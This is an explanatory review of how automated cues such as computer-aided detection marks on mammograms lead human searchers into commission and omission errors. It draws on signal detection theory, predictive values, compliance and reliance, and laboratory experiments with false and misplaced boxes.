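# Following false cues and missing unmarked targets: two costs of automated cueing in human visual search

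## Automated cues and the four ways they can turn out

Automated cueing is the use of software to mark suspected targets for a person searching an image or scene. The target might be a tumour in a mammogram, a weapon in a suitcase or a vehicle in drone video. The mark, called a cue, may be a circle, an arrow or an alert. Cues are sometimes wrong, and a wrong cue can lead a person to make an error they would have avoided if searching alone.

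Suppose the software circles a patch of healthy tissue in a mammogram. The radiologist would otherwise have passed over the patch, but because of the circle she looks again, decides the tissue is a little irregular and calls the woman back for tests, which may include a needle biopsy. This is a commission error, in which the observer reports a target because a cue indicated one. Now suppose another mammogram contains a small cancer and the software leaves it unmarked. The radiologist sees no circle, looks over the image and judges it normal. This is an omission error, in which the observer fails to report a target that the system left unmarked.

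Both women are invented. Real cases are hard to document because a screening centre learns of an overlooked cancer only when the woman develops symptoms or comes back for her next screening, up to three years later. Even then, nobody knows what the radiologist would have done without the software. Both errors are fairly easy to produce in the laboratory. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) trained volunteers to look for masses in real mammogram images. Wrong prompts led the volunteers to overlook more masses and to report more that were not there.

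### What a correct cue saves

People accept imperfect cues because searching without them is slow and often fails. *The message matters* (2024) cites an estimate that initial screening misses 20–40% of breast cancers.

The slowness comes from having to inspect things one at a time. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give the average time to find a target as

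search time = a + nT/2

where n is the number of non-target objects in the scene and T is the time it takes to inspect one of them and reject it. The division by two is there because the observer will, on average, come upon the target after inspecting half of the objects. The constant a covers what happens once the observer has a candidate: confirming that it really is the target, and responding. Real searches depart from this model (a conspicuous colour or size lets people skip many of the objects), but Warden and colleagues consider it a reasonable approximation for many applied tasks.

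A correct cue leaves only one object to inspect, so the search time falls to about a + T. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, a cue that was never wrong cut the time people took to find objects placed around a room from 10 seconds to 5. Warden and colleagues calculate from this that a was 4.6 seconds and T was 0.33 seconds. With these values, each additional object adds about a sixth of a second to an unaided search and nothing to a cued one, so a cue saves the most time in a cluttered scene. The time saved also depends on how easy the cue is to use. An arrow that pointed at the object through a headset saved 5 seconds and a highlighted spot on a small map saved 4, while a picture of the object, which gave no location, saved only 1.

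With the cue, nearly all of the 5 seconds is a, which includes the time for confirmation. During confirmation, the observer has a chance to discover that the cue points at the wrong thing. An observer who wants to go even faster can cut little except that check.

The formula also assumes that a target is present. When there is none, a thorough observer has to inspect all n objects. The absence of a cue shortens the search only if the observer takes it as a sign that the scene is empty. Human-factors researchers use "reliance" for treating the absence of a cue this way and "compliance" for acting on a cue.

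### Four outcomes

A target is either present or absent, and the system either marks something or does not. This gives four possible outcomes, and the observer can make a different error in each.

| Target? | Cue? | Outcome for the system | Error still open to the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | Hit | Dismissing a correct cue |
| Absent | Yes | False alarm | Commission error |
| Present | No | Miss | Omission error |
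| Absent | No | Correct rejection | Reporting a target unprompted |

Researchers use "miss" and "false alarm" for both people and machines, which causes confusion. Kunar and colleagues use "miss" when a volunteer fails to find a cancer, while Warden and colleagues use "automation miss" when the software fails to find the target. These events need different names because one can happen without the other. In a false-alarm cue or a missed target, the error is the system's, and the observer may still catch it. Failing to catch a false-alarm cue is a commission error, and failing to catch a target the system missed is an omission error.

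When an image has many places to look, the software can produce a false alarm and a miss together. For example, it can circle healthy tissue on one side of a mammogram and leave a tumour unmarked on the other. With such a misplaced cue, the observer risks both following the false cue and missing the tumour.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, uses two numbers to describe a detector. Suppose the software scores each candidate on how suspicious it looks and marks those that score above a threshold. Targets score higher than non-targets on average, but the scores overlap. The sensitivity index, d', is the distance between the average target score and the average non-target score, in standard deviations. The simplest version assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. The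 criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means a cautious detector, which marks a candidate only when the evidence is strong.

Both numbers follow from two shares: H, the share of targets that the detector marks, and F, the share of non-targets that it marks. With z as the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve,

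d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A detector that marks 75% of targets and 10% of non-targets has z values of 0.67 and −1.28, so d' is about 1.95 and c about 0.30. If each image is a single candidate and 500 of 1,000 images contain a target, the detector produces 375 hits, 125 misses, 50 false alarms and 450 correct rejections.

The software's developers may find 125 missed targets too many and lower the threshold until it marks 90% of targets. Its ability to tell targets from non-targets has not changed, so d' stays at 1.95 and it now marks 25% of non-targets. Misses fall from 125 to 50, and false alarms rise from 50 to 125. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of system error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a higher d'. The choice of threshold therefore also determines whether observers have more opportunities to follow false cues or to miss unmarked targets.

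### Rare targets

Prevalence is the share of images that contain a target. The 50% in the example is typical of laboratory experiments but far higher than in screening, where Kunar and colleagues give an estimate of 0.86% for cancers in British mammograms. If prevalence were 1%, ten of every 1,000 images would contain a target. The same detector, with the same d' and criterion, would mark seven or eight of those ten, along with 99 of the 990 images without a target.

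Rarity also changes how people search, with or without software. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had twelve observers look for tools among semitransparent, overlapping objects. The observers overlooked 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did. At 10% prevalence they overlooked 16%, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

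A shift of criterion is a better-supported explanation for the low-prevalence effect than haste. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding in the literature that observers' d' changes little when targets are rare, while their criterion becomes more conservative. They can still tell a target from a non-target about as well, but they want more evidence before they report one. They also tend to give up sooner. People do respond faster when targets are rare, but Kunar and colleagues point to experiments in which the effect persisted even when observers were told to slow down or made to wait before each response. Letting observers correct accidental keypresses reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

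It is not settled whether this effect carries over from the laboratory to working professionals. Caruso and colleagues cite recent studies of road-hazard detection and blood-cell identification in which the effect appeared only when observers received feedback on their accuracy. Radiologists get very little feedback, and get it late, so one would expect a weaker effect in the clinic.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that radiologists missed far more cancers in the clinic, where cancer was rare, than in the laboratory, where it was common. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service, slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory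 session, where half the cases were positive, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. False reports rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. The two settings also differed in more than prevalence, since in the laboratory the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on the answer. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. That is a fair reply, but the gap between 12% and 30% still doesn't cleanly measure the effect of rarity.

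The low-prevalence effect makes it harder to measure the harm done by missing cues. Observers who have never seen a cue still overlook many rare targets, so an unreported cancer that was left unmarked does not prove that the missing mark did harm. Measuring that harm requires an unaided baseline, meaning performance on the same or equivalent images without any cueing system. If observers overlook 20% of certain targets unaided and 35% of the same targets when a cueing system is running but has left them unmarked, the system accounts for only 15 of the 35 percentage points. The figures from Evans and colleagues cannot serve as this baseline because their images carried software marks in both settings.

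### Computer-aided detection

Those marks came from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious regions in medical images for a human reader. In mammography, it typically places a conspicuous symbol over the suspicious tissue. Newer systems also show scores. In the experiment reported in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists saw a score for the whole examination and prompts with the location and score of each finding.

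Older systems could place many marks. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) describes a test on 120 mammography cases, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found after a negative screening. The software placed 340 marks, almost three per case. It marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 cancer cases and placed at least one mark on 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. That is 82%, compared with 10% for the example detector, although each case includes several films and so has several chances for a false mark.

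Nineteen radiologists read these cases with and without CAD. With it, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the cancer-free cases instead of 16.9%. The pooled figures give a d' of about 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it, while c falls from about 0.71 to 0.45. On these numbers, the radiologists became more willing to call something suspicious but hardly any better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. However, these were difficult cancers, and pooling the results hides differences among the radiologists.

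The timing of the marks also matters. When CAD is used as a second reader, the radiologist first reads the images unaided, then calls up the marks and goes back over the images to assess the marks. When CAD is used as a concurrent reader, the marks are available from the start and the radiologist reads the images once. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, states that most commercial algorithms are validated for one of these two uses.

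Second reading adds a round of checking to the full unaided search, so it can make the radiologist more accurate but not faster. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, a study from a British lung-screening trial, suggests that this extra round may be why radiologists have been slow to adopt CAD for finding lung nodules. Concurrent reading is quicker, and according to the European guide, several studies, often of a single task, found it only minimally less accurate. But a radiologist who sees the marks from the start may never carry out the unaided search, which is the only way to find a cancer the software has missed.

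## Compliance and reliance, and when each becomes excessive

A radiologist who skims the unmarked parts of a mammogram is using the absence of marks as information. This can be sensible if the software rarely misses a cancer, because fully searching every unmarked film takes time that she could spend on the marked ones. It can also be a mistake, but a single overlooked cancer doesn't show that it was, because even a sensible policy will miss some. We need a standard for how much people should follow cues before we can say that they follow them too much.

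### Responses and errors

The terms compliance and reliance come from Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a visual detection task modelled on running a production plant, with an indicator that sometimes warned them. The students partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. These were hardest to ignore when the display combined the warning with the thing they had to judge. Meyer inferred that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, and made the distinction part of a general analysis in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004).

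Operators comply when they act as if a target is present because the system gives a cue, and they rely when they act as if none is present because it gives no cue. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe a compliant operator as one who quickly turns from the current activity to the alarm, and a reliant operator as one who attends to other tasks and expects an alert when something happens. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, add that inaction counts as reliance only if the absence of a cue is the reason for it. A radiologist who passes a plainly healthy, unmarked mammogram has not relied on the system, because she would have passed the mammogram anyway.

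In simulated flights, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues found that pilots with an automated aid sometimes overlooked problems that the aid had not announced (omission errors) and sometimes followed the aid when it was wrong (commission errors). They called the tendency behind both automation bias, and defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*). According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, a person who makes a commission error may never check the other available information, or may follow the aid even though that information contradicts it.

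Meyer's terms, compliance and reliance, describe responses to the system, while Mosier and Skitka's terms, commission and omission errors, describe what follows when the system is wrong. Complying with a correct cue finds a target, while complying with a false alarm is a commission error. Relying on the absence of a cue saves time when there is no target and produces an omission error when there is one. Alberdi and colleagues similarly link undue compliance to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. However, they count compliance as undue whenever the warning was incorrect, so they judge the response by its outcome. Someone who always follows a cue that is right 95% of the time will be wrong 5% of the time, but may still be following it exactly as often as they should.

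Many writers use "over-reliance" for both costs. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, for example, call over-reliance the central concern of automation bias just after defining automation bias to include both kinds of error. This usage obscures which response is excessive, although the two excesses need opposite corrections. In Meyer's terms, a radiologist who recalls too many women because of false marks is over-compliant, while one who skips unmarked tissue is over-reliant.

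### What a cue is worth

Compliance is trusting a cue when it appears, and reliance is trusting that no target is present when no cue appears. A cue's positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that it marks a real target, and the system's negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that no target is present when no cue appears. Following Meyer's analysis, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) state in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should depend on PPV and not on NPV, while reliance should depend on NPV and not on PPV. Once a cue has appeared, for example, NPV no longer matters to how the observer should respond. Experiments are needed to test whether people follow this standard.

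At 50% prevalence, the example detector from the previous section places 375 correct cues and 50 false ones in 1,000 images, so its PPV is 375/425, or 88%. It leaves 575 images unmarked, of which 450 have no target, so its NPV is 78%.

At 1% prevalence, the same detector places on average 7.5 correct cues and 99 false ones, so its PPV drops to 7%. Of the 893.5 images it leaves unmarked, 891 have no target, so its NPV rises to 99.7%. An observer who moves from a laboratory where targets are common to a clinic where they are rare should comply much less with the detector's cues and rely much more on their absence, if the consequences of errors stay the same.

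The 99.7% is less impressive than it looks, because a system that never marked anything would have an NPV of 99% at this prevalence. The example detector still misses a quarter of all targets, as it did when targets were common, and an observer who relied on it completely would miss all of those targets too.

### A rule for observers with evidence of their own

An observer who could see only the cue would need only its predictive values, but one who can also see the image has to combine the cue with what the image shows. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) set out the standard method for doing this, which follows from Bayes' theorem, in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*.

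Let p be the probability of a target given what the system has done. After a cue, p is the PPV; without one, it is 1 − NPV. Let L be the likelihood ratio of the observer's own evidence, meaning how many times more likely the object is to look like this if it is a target than if it is not. The odds that it is a target are then L × p/(1 − p). A false report costs C_F more than a correct rejection, and an overlooked target costs C_M more than a correct report. Reporting is the better choice when the odds of a target are greater than C_F/C_M, which gives the rule: say "target" when

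L > (1 − p)/p × C_F/C_M

The observer's evidence, L, has to exceed the odds against a target given the cue, multiplied by the cost ratio. The table shows the L needed with the example detector when the cost ratio is 1.

| | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 88% | 7% |
| Negative predictive value | 78% | 99.7% |
| L needed after a cue | 0.13 | 13 |
| L needed without a cue | 3.6 | 356 |
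| L needed with no system at all | 1 | 99 |

At 50% prevalence, an observer should report a cued object even if it looks somewhat more like a non-target than a target. At 1%, the observer should report it only if it looks at least 13 times more like a target than a non-target. That is still a much lower threshold than the factor of 99 an observer should require without a cue.

In both columns, the L needed without a cue is 27 times the L needed with one. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the best separation between the two thresholds depends only on the quality of the system. Prevalence and costs move both thresholds up or down together, and the observer's skill does not enter the calculation of L.

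The relative severity of the two errors can matter as much as prevalence. Suppose overlooking a cancer is 99 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. At 1% prevalence, this offsets the 99-to-1 odds against cancer, so the thresholds are the ones in the 50% column. A radiologist should then recall a woman whose marked tissue looks mildly reassuring, even though 93% of the marks are false. The radiologist would make many commission errors without complying too much. If the two errors were equally bad, the same behaviour would be gross over-compliance. The ratio of 99 is invented, but anyone who claims that a radiologist follows marks too readily has to assume some ratio.

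### Errors under the best possible use

An observer who follows the rule perfectly still makes more errors of certain kinds than an unaided observer. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology article, gives formulas that calculate hit and false-alarm rates separately for trials on which the system is right and trials on which it is wrong, then average them, weighted by how often each type of trial occurs.

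Suppose that half of 1,000 images contain a target, that both kinds of error are equally serious, and that the observer has a d' of 2, about the same as the software's. The table gives the expected number of errors, rounded to whole images.

| | Images | Errors unaided | Errors with the system, used optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, marked | 375 | 59 | 8 |
| Target, unmarked | 125 | 20 | 45 |
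| No target, marked | 50 | 8 | 25 |
| No target, unmarked | 450 | 71 | 23 |
| All images | 1,000 | 159 | 101 |

The system prevents more than a third of the errors, but it more than doubles the errors on unmarked targets and triples those on falsely marked images. The observer could avoid these extra errors by being more sceptical of the system, but would then make more errors in total, because 101 is the lowest total this observer and detector can reach together.

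So showing that people overlook more targets when the system leaves them unmarked shows a cost, but not an excess. To show an excess, one has to measure how far people move their criterion and compare that with how far they should. Wiczorek and colleagues measure each response as a shift from the criterion, c, that the same people use when there is no system:

compliance = c(no system) − c(cue)

reliance = c(no cue) − c(no system)

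For the observer in the table, the best shifts are 1.01 standard deviations for compliance and 0.64 for reliance. Larger shifts would be over-compliance and over-reliance. The comparison assumes that the starting criterion was sound. An observer who was already too cautious when working alone could shift by the right amount and still require too much evidence.

Meyer and Kuchar use a single measure, the actual separation between the two thresholds divided by the best separation (both on a logarithmic scale). A ratio above 1 means the observer gives the system too much weight. The ratio is convenient for comparing systems, but someone who complies too much and relies too little can have the same ratio as someone who uses the system well.

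### How people compare with the standard

In experiments that make this comparison, people mostly give good systems too little weight. Douer and Meyer had 60 students act as quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed the system's classification. Forty percent of items were defective, and students lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting a good one. The experimenters controlled how well students could tell the items apart by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Half of the students worked at a d' of 1 and half at 2.3. Each student used two systems, one with a d' of 1 and one with a d' of 2.3.

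The weaker students separated their two cutoffs by 2.0 standard deviations when using the better system, but should have separated them by 3.9. Their combined d' was 2.0, lower than the 2.3 they would have reached by ignoring the rectangles and copying the system. The stronger students separated their cutoffs by 0.7 when using the weaker system, which was exactly right on average. In the other two combinations of students and system, the separation was about a quarter to a third too small.

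Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar shortfall in a task closer to visual search, in which students had two seconds to find a 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits. Copying the cues would have given a d' of 1.93 with one system and 3.03 with the other, but students using the cues reached at most 1.64 and 2.39 in any block of trials. Earlier researchers had proposed that users move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tests this account, which it calls a sluggish contingent cutoff strategy.

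If a system marks targets and non-targets at the same rate, its cues don't change the odds that an item is a target, so any shift in response to them is excessive. The students in Meyer's 2001 experiment changed their responses to such cues anyway. Meyer and Kuchar conclude from this and similar work that people tend to give too much weight to invalid aids and too little to valid ones.

These results do not show that radiologists also under-use their software. The rule assumes that, for a given kind of image, what the observer sees and what the system detects are uncorrelated. An experimenter can arrange this by generating the cues separately from the stimuli, but Meyer and Kuchar acknowledge that in practice the observer and the system often receive correlated information. If the software marks a patch because it is bright and irregular, and the radiologist has already taken those features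 into account, she learns little from the mark. The best shift is then smaller than the rule gives, so a radiologist who seems to shift too little could be responding correctly.

### Where people look and what they conclude

In the cases so far, the observer has seen the object and only had to decide what it was. In a cluttered image, a cue can also change which objects the observer sees.

Alberdi and colleagues distinguish two routes to omission errors. In what they call reduced search, the observer stops before examining the whole image and misses a target in the part they didn't examine. With a raised diagnostic threshold, the observer sees the target but requires more evidence to report it because it isn't marked. Their example is a radiologist who sees a moderately suspicious feature. Without the software, she would recall the patient to be safe, but with it she waits to see whether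 it marks the feature.

Commission errors can arise in the same two ways. A false mark can draw the observer to a patch they would otherwise have passed over, and they may then report a target there even though their criterion hasn't changed. Or the mark can lower the amount of evidence they require to report a target in a patch they would have inspected anyway.

The decision rule sets a standard only for the judgement. Search needs its own standard because looking takes time. With the example detector at 1% prevalence, about one in 357 unmarked images contains a target, compared with one in 100 images when there is no system. When time is short, it is therefore reasonable to spend less of it on unmarked images. Alberdi and colleagues call this normative reliance, and add that it is especially likely when there are too many marks for the observer to analyse each one in detail.

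A cue can also make people look harder. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment that found signs that sensitivity (d') differed between trials with and without an alert, perhaps because people collect evidence more carefully after an alert. If so, the cue raised d' at the marked location as well as lowering the criterion.

Yes-or-no answers alone are poor evidence for separating these effects. An observer who skips half of the image finds fewer targets and also mistakes fewer non-targets for targets. This resembles a more cautious criterion, even if the observer judged every inspected object by the usual one. Researchers need other evidence, such as search times, eye movements or reported locations.

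Some omission errors made while using a cueing system involve no reliance on it. Alberdi and colleagues point out that false marks take time and effort to process, which can leave too little of either for the rest of the image. In their mammography work, they found errors that they could not attribute to complacency and that occurred alongside stated mistrust of the software, so they object to "over-reliance" and "complacency" as general explanations. Someone who misses a tumour because they spent their time dismissing false marks was distracted by the system, and telling them to trust it less would not help.

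### The misplaced cue

Meyer's definitions fit a single alarm well, because the operator can comply when it sounds or rely when it doesn't, but can't do both at once. They are harder to apply to a misplaced cue. When the software circles healthy tissue and leaves a tumour elsewhere unmarked, the radiologist may well overlook the tumour because it has no circle. This looks like reliance, but reliance seems impossible for the image as a whole because the software has given a cue.

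The definitions work if one applies them to each location separately. The radiologist shows compliance if she accepts the circled tissue as a tumour, and reliance if she passes over the real tumour because it has no circle. She can make either error without the other, since she may dismiss the circle and still miss the tumour, or accept the circle and still find the tumour.

Scoring by image can hide both commission and omission errors. If an image contains a cancer but the software marks only the wrong place, the software still gets credit for a hit. A radiologist who recalls the patient because of that mark also gets credit for a hit, despite following a false cue and missing the cancer. Only a record of where the radiologist thought the cancer was would reveal the errors. Such cases may be common with software that places many marks. In the 2003 mammography test, the software averaged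 almost three marks per case, so many of the 15 women whose cancers it left unmarked probably had marks elsewhere on their films.

In some tasks, compliance with a misplaced cue makes reliance reasonable. If an image can contain at most one target and a cue has an 88% chance of being on it, the chance that a target is anywhere else is at most 12%. An observer who accepts the cue therefore has good reason to stop searching, but one who inspects the marked object and rejects it should search the rest of the image. Where an image can contain several targets, as a mammogram can, finding one is a much weaker reason to stop.

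A misplaced cue also makes the omission error harder to explain. The observer may have missed the target because it had no mark, or because the false mark held their attention. An experiment can separate the two by showing the same target in three conditions: with no system, with a system that marks nothing in the image, and with a system that marks something else. The increase in misses from the first condition to the second measures the effect of the system leaving the image unmarked. Any further increase from the second to the third comes from the false mark.

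### Choosing a baseline

Comparing marked and unmarked targets within the same set of images can be a misleading way to measure the harm from missing cues. If radiologists overlook 16% of the cancers that the software marked and 32% of those it left unmarked, the missing marks appear to have doubled the miss rate.

The marks may have had no effect. Suppose half of the cancers are easy to detect and half are hard. The software marks 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. With the software switched off, radiologists overlook 5% of the easy cancers and 35% of the hard ones. Of every 100 cancers, the software would mark 47.5 easy and 27.5 hard ones, and the radiologists overlook 16% of these. It would leave 2.5 easy and 22.5 hard ones unmarked, and the radiologists overlook 32% of those. These are the same figures as before, but from radiologists who never saw a mark.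 They overlook more of the unmarked cancers because those cancers are harder for people as well as for software to detect.

Misses with an aid have to be compared with misses of the same targets without one. Skitka's report describes an experiment that made this comparison. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events, and Skitka warned them that it was not completely reliable. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 among students without it. Both groups faced the same six events, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and those without it to about 84.

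On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. This looks like clear over-compliance, because the students knew their instruments were always accurate, and under the decision rule a contradicting gauge should have outweighed any instruction from the aid. That reading is open to doubt mainly because checking a gauge took attention away from the continuous joystick task. Excessive trust in the aid is also a poor explanation, since the students thought on average that it gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

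Skitka reports no unaided comparison for these errors, reasoning that a commission error is possible only when there is an aid to follow. That is true by definition, but in image search one can still measure how often unaided observers report the same non-target. The comparison matters because software tends to mark things that look like targets, and people mistake those for targets too. As with unmarked targets, only the increase over the unaided rate is due to the software.

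Practice can distort the comparison as well. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students alternated between blocks of trials without and with cues. For the two less accurate systems, their d' was 0.98 without cues, 1.64 with cues, 1.41 without and 1.46 with. From the first two blocks alone, the cues would seem to have helped a great deal. By the last two, the students had become better at the task and the cues made almost no difference.

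The first look in second-reader CAD isn't a clean baseline either, because the radiologist knows that the marks are coming. If she puts off doubtful recalls until they appear, as in the example from Alberdi and colleagues, she will recall fewer patients on her first look than she would without the software. A study that uses the first look as its baseline will then underestimate how many cancers she would have reported alone, and therefore how much harm is done when the software leaves a cancer unmarked.

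## Following a cue that marks no target

A false mark can draw a radiologist to healthy tissue and make her more willing to call it abnormal. It can also lead her to inspect that tissue first and to cut her checking short. Any of these effects can contribute to a commission error, and experiments have only partly separated them.

### From the mark to the error

Conspicuous marks attract attention whether or not the observer wants them to. Kunar and Watson (2023) explain this in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* with a priority map, a mental ranking of the places in a scene by how strongly each attracts attention. A red box puts its location at or near the top. People can sometimes suppress a signal they know is irrelevant, but doing so completely is hard. In one of their experiments, the boxes still influenced volunteers who had read an instruction,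 partly in capital letters, to ignore them.

Inspecting the marked place first can cause errors even if the observer's standards stay the same. Suppose a radiologist mistakes 10% of a certain kind of harmless patch for tumours when she looks at them closely. Working alone, she looks closely at only half of these patches, so she reports 5% of them as tumours. If the software marks them all, she looks closely at them all and reports 10%.

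A cue lowers the amount of evidence a searcher needs to call an object a target. This changes her judgment only when the evidence falls between the lowered threshold and her usual one, so clear-cut objects are unaffected. The same shift therefore causes far more commission errors when non-targets look a lot like targets than when they don't.

Observers cut their checking short partly because accepting the marked item ends the search, while rejecting it means searching the rest of the scene. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, point out that people do not clearly remember where they have already looked and can rarely search exhaustively. They always have to decide when to stop, and a plausible marked object gives them a reason to do so. In Kunar and Watson's experiment with the capital letters, volunteers had ten seconds for each mammogram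 but used less than two on average.

### A red box on a mammogram

Kunar and colleagues measured the result in three experiments, each with 24 volunteers who had no medical training. The experimenters pasted four cancerous and four benign masses into normal mammograms. Volunteers first had to pass a test classifying masses in 24 practice images. In the experiment, they pressed one key if they saw a mass and another if they didn't. After reporting a mass, they said whether it was cancerous or benign. They received no feedback.

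Experiment 3 had no prompts and serves as the baseline. In Experiments 4 and 5, a red box appeared as a prompt on 80% of the mammograms with a mass and 25% of those without one. When there was a mass, three-quarters of the boxes enclosed it and the rest were elsewhere in the breast. The table shows how often volunteers reported a mass in a mammogram that had none.

| | Unaided (Experiment 3) | Prompts in use, no box on this image | Prompts in use, false box |
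|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 4, 4% prevalence | 13.1% | 32.2% | 47.0% |
| Experiment 4, 50% prevalence | 10.8% | 27.4% | 45.6% |
| Experiment 5, 50% prevalence | 10.8% | 6.9% | 11.25% |

In every row, volunteers reported more non-existent masses with a false box than with no box. The difference in Experiment 4 was statistically reliable. Kunar and colleagues tested Experiment 5 only in combination with the low-prevalence part of Experiment 4, so its rise of four percentage points is less certain on its own.

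Volunteers never said where they saw a mass, so some of these reports may have been about tissue outside the box. The comparison is still valid because the experimenters placed the boxes on empty mammograms at random.

### Why Experiment 4 produced so many more errors

Experiment 5 repeated the 50%-prevalence part of Experiment 4 with new volunteers, and false reports fell by three-quarters, both with a false box (from 45.6% to 11.25%) and without one. Because prevalence was the same in both, the gap between the 47.0% found with rare targets in Experiment 4 and the 11.25% in Experiment 5 doesn't show that rare targets make false prompts more dangerous.

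The volunteers in Experiment 4 also searched 5,000 low-prevalence mammograms, either before or after the 50%-prevalence part. They seem to have hurried in the 50%-prevalence part, taking 1.3 to 1.4 seconds to correctly reject an empty mammogram, compared with 2.3 to 2.5 seconds in Experiment 5. Volunteers in long laboratory searches sometimes stop looking properly. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment with 1,000 mammograms per condition in which one volunteer answered 82.5% of the trials in one condition in under a fifth of a second. The analysis excluded that volunteer and discarded another 14.3% of the data because the responses were too fast or too slow.

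A minority of volunteers could account for much of the gap. The standard error for false boxes in the 50%-prevalence part of Experiment 4 implies a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points between volunteers, compared with 15 in Experiment 5. Some volunteers must have reported a mass on most of the falsely marked images and others on very few. If nine or ten of the 24 had reported a mass on every falsely marked image, and the rest had behaved like the volunteers in Experiment 5, the average would have been about what Kunar and colleagues found.

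The volunteers' criteria, calculated from the pooled hits and false alarms, also suggest that the experiments differed more in how ready volunteers were to report a mass in any image than in how they responded to the box. The criterion fell by about 0.29 standard deviations when a box appeared in Experiment 4 and by 0.24 in Experiment 5. Without a box, it was −0.37 in Experiment 4 and 0.09 in Experiment 5. Because the criterion started lower in Experiment 4, a similar shift led to many more false reports.

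These shifts are also smaller than they should have been. At both prevalences, the odds that a mammogram contained a mass were 12 times higher with a box than without one. Given how well the volunteers could tell masses from normal tissue, the best shift was about 0.9 standard deviations in Experiment 5 and around 1.5 in Experiment 4. These figures are rough because pooling hides the differences between volunteers and between easy and hard masses. Still, they match the earlier finding that people tend to give useful aids too little weight. Kunar and colleagues interpret the false reports as overreliance, but by the standard of the decision rule, the volunteers did not move their criterion too far in response to the box. Their general readiness to report a mass does look excessive. In the low-prevalence part of Experiment 4, they reported a mass in about a third of the empty images that had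 no box, even though the odds against a mass were 24 to 1.

Comparisons with unaided search gave different results in each experiment. In Experiment 5, a false box raised false reports by only half a percentage point over the unaided rate. Most of the gap between images with and without a box arose because volunteers reported fewer masses when there was no box. Across all the empty mammograms, they made false reports on 8%, compared with 10.8% unaided, so the prompts did not increase false reports overall. In the low-prevalence part of Experiment 4, the rates were 36% with prompts and 13% unaided. Since each experiment used different people, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. The large rise in Experiment 4 is less likely to be chance, but the long and tedious task may have contributed as much as the prompts.

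### When the box is in the wrong place

Misplaced boxes led volunteers to overlook more of the real masses. The table gives the percentage overlooked.

| | Unaided (Experiment 3) | No box | Misplaced box | Correct box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, Experiment 4, 4% prevalence | 20.0% | 16.3% | 24.4% | 3.0% |
| Benign masses, Experiment 4, 4% prevalence | 8.5% | 6.6% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Cancers, Experiment 5, 50% prevalence | 8.5% | 14.6% | 17.7% | 2.6% |
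| Benign masses, Experiment 5, 50% prevalence | 2.7% | 4.4% | 15.4% | 3.3% |

The effect of the false mark is clearest for the benign masses, which were smoother than the cancers and easier to see. Volunteers rarely missed them when there was no box, but a box elsewhere in the image roughly tripled the misses. Since volunteers could evidently find these masses, the box probably drew their attention away or gave them a reason to stop searching.

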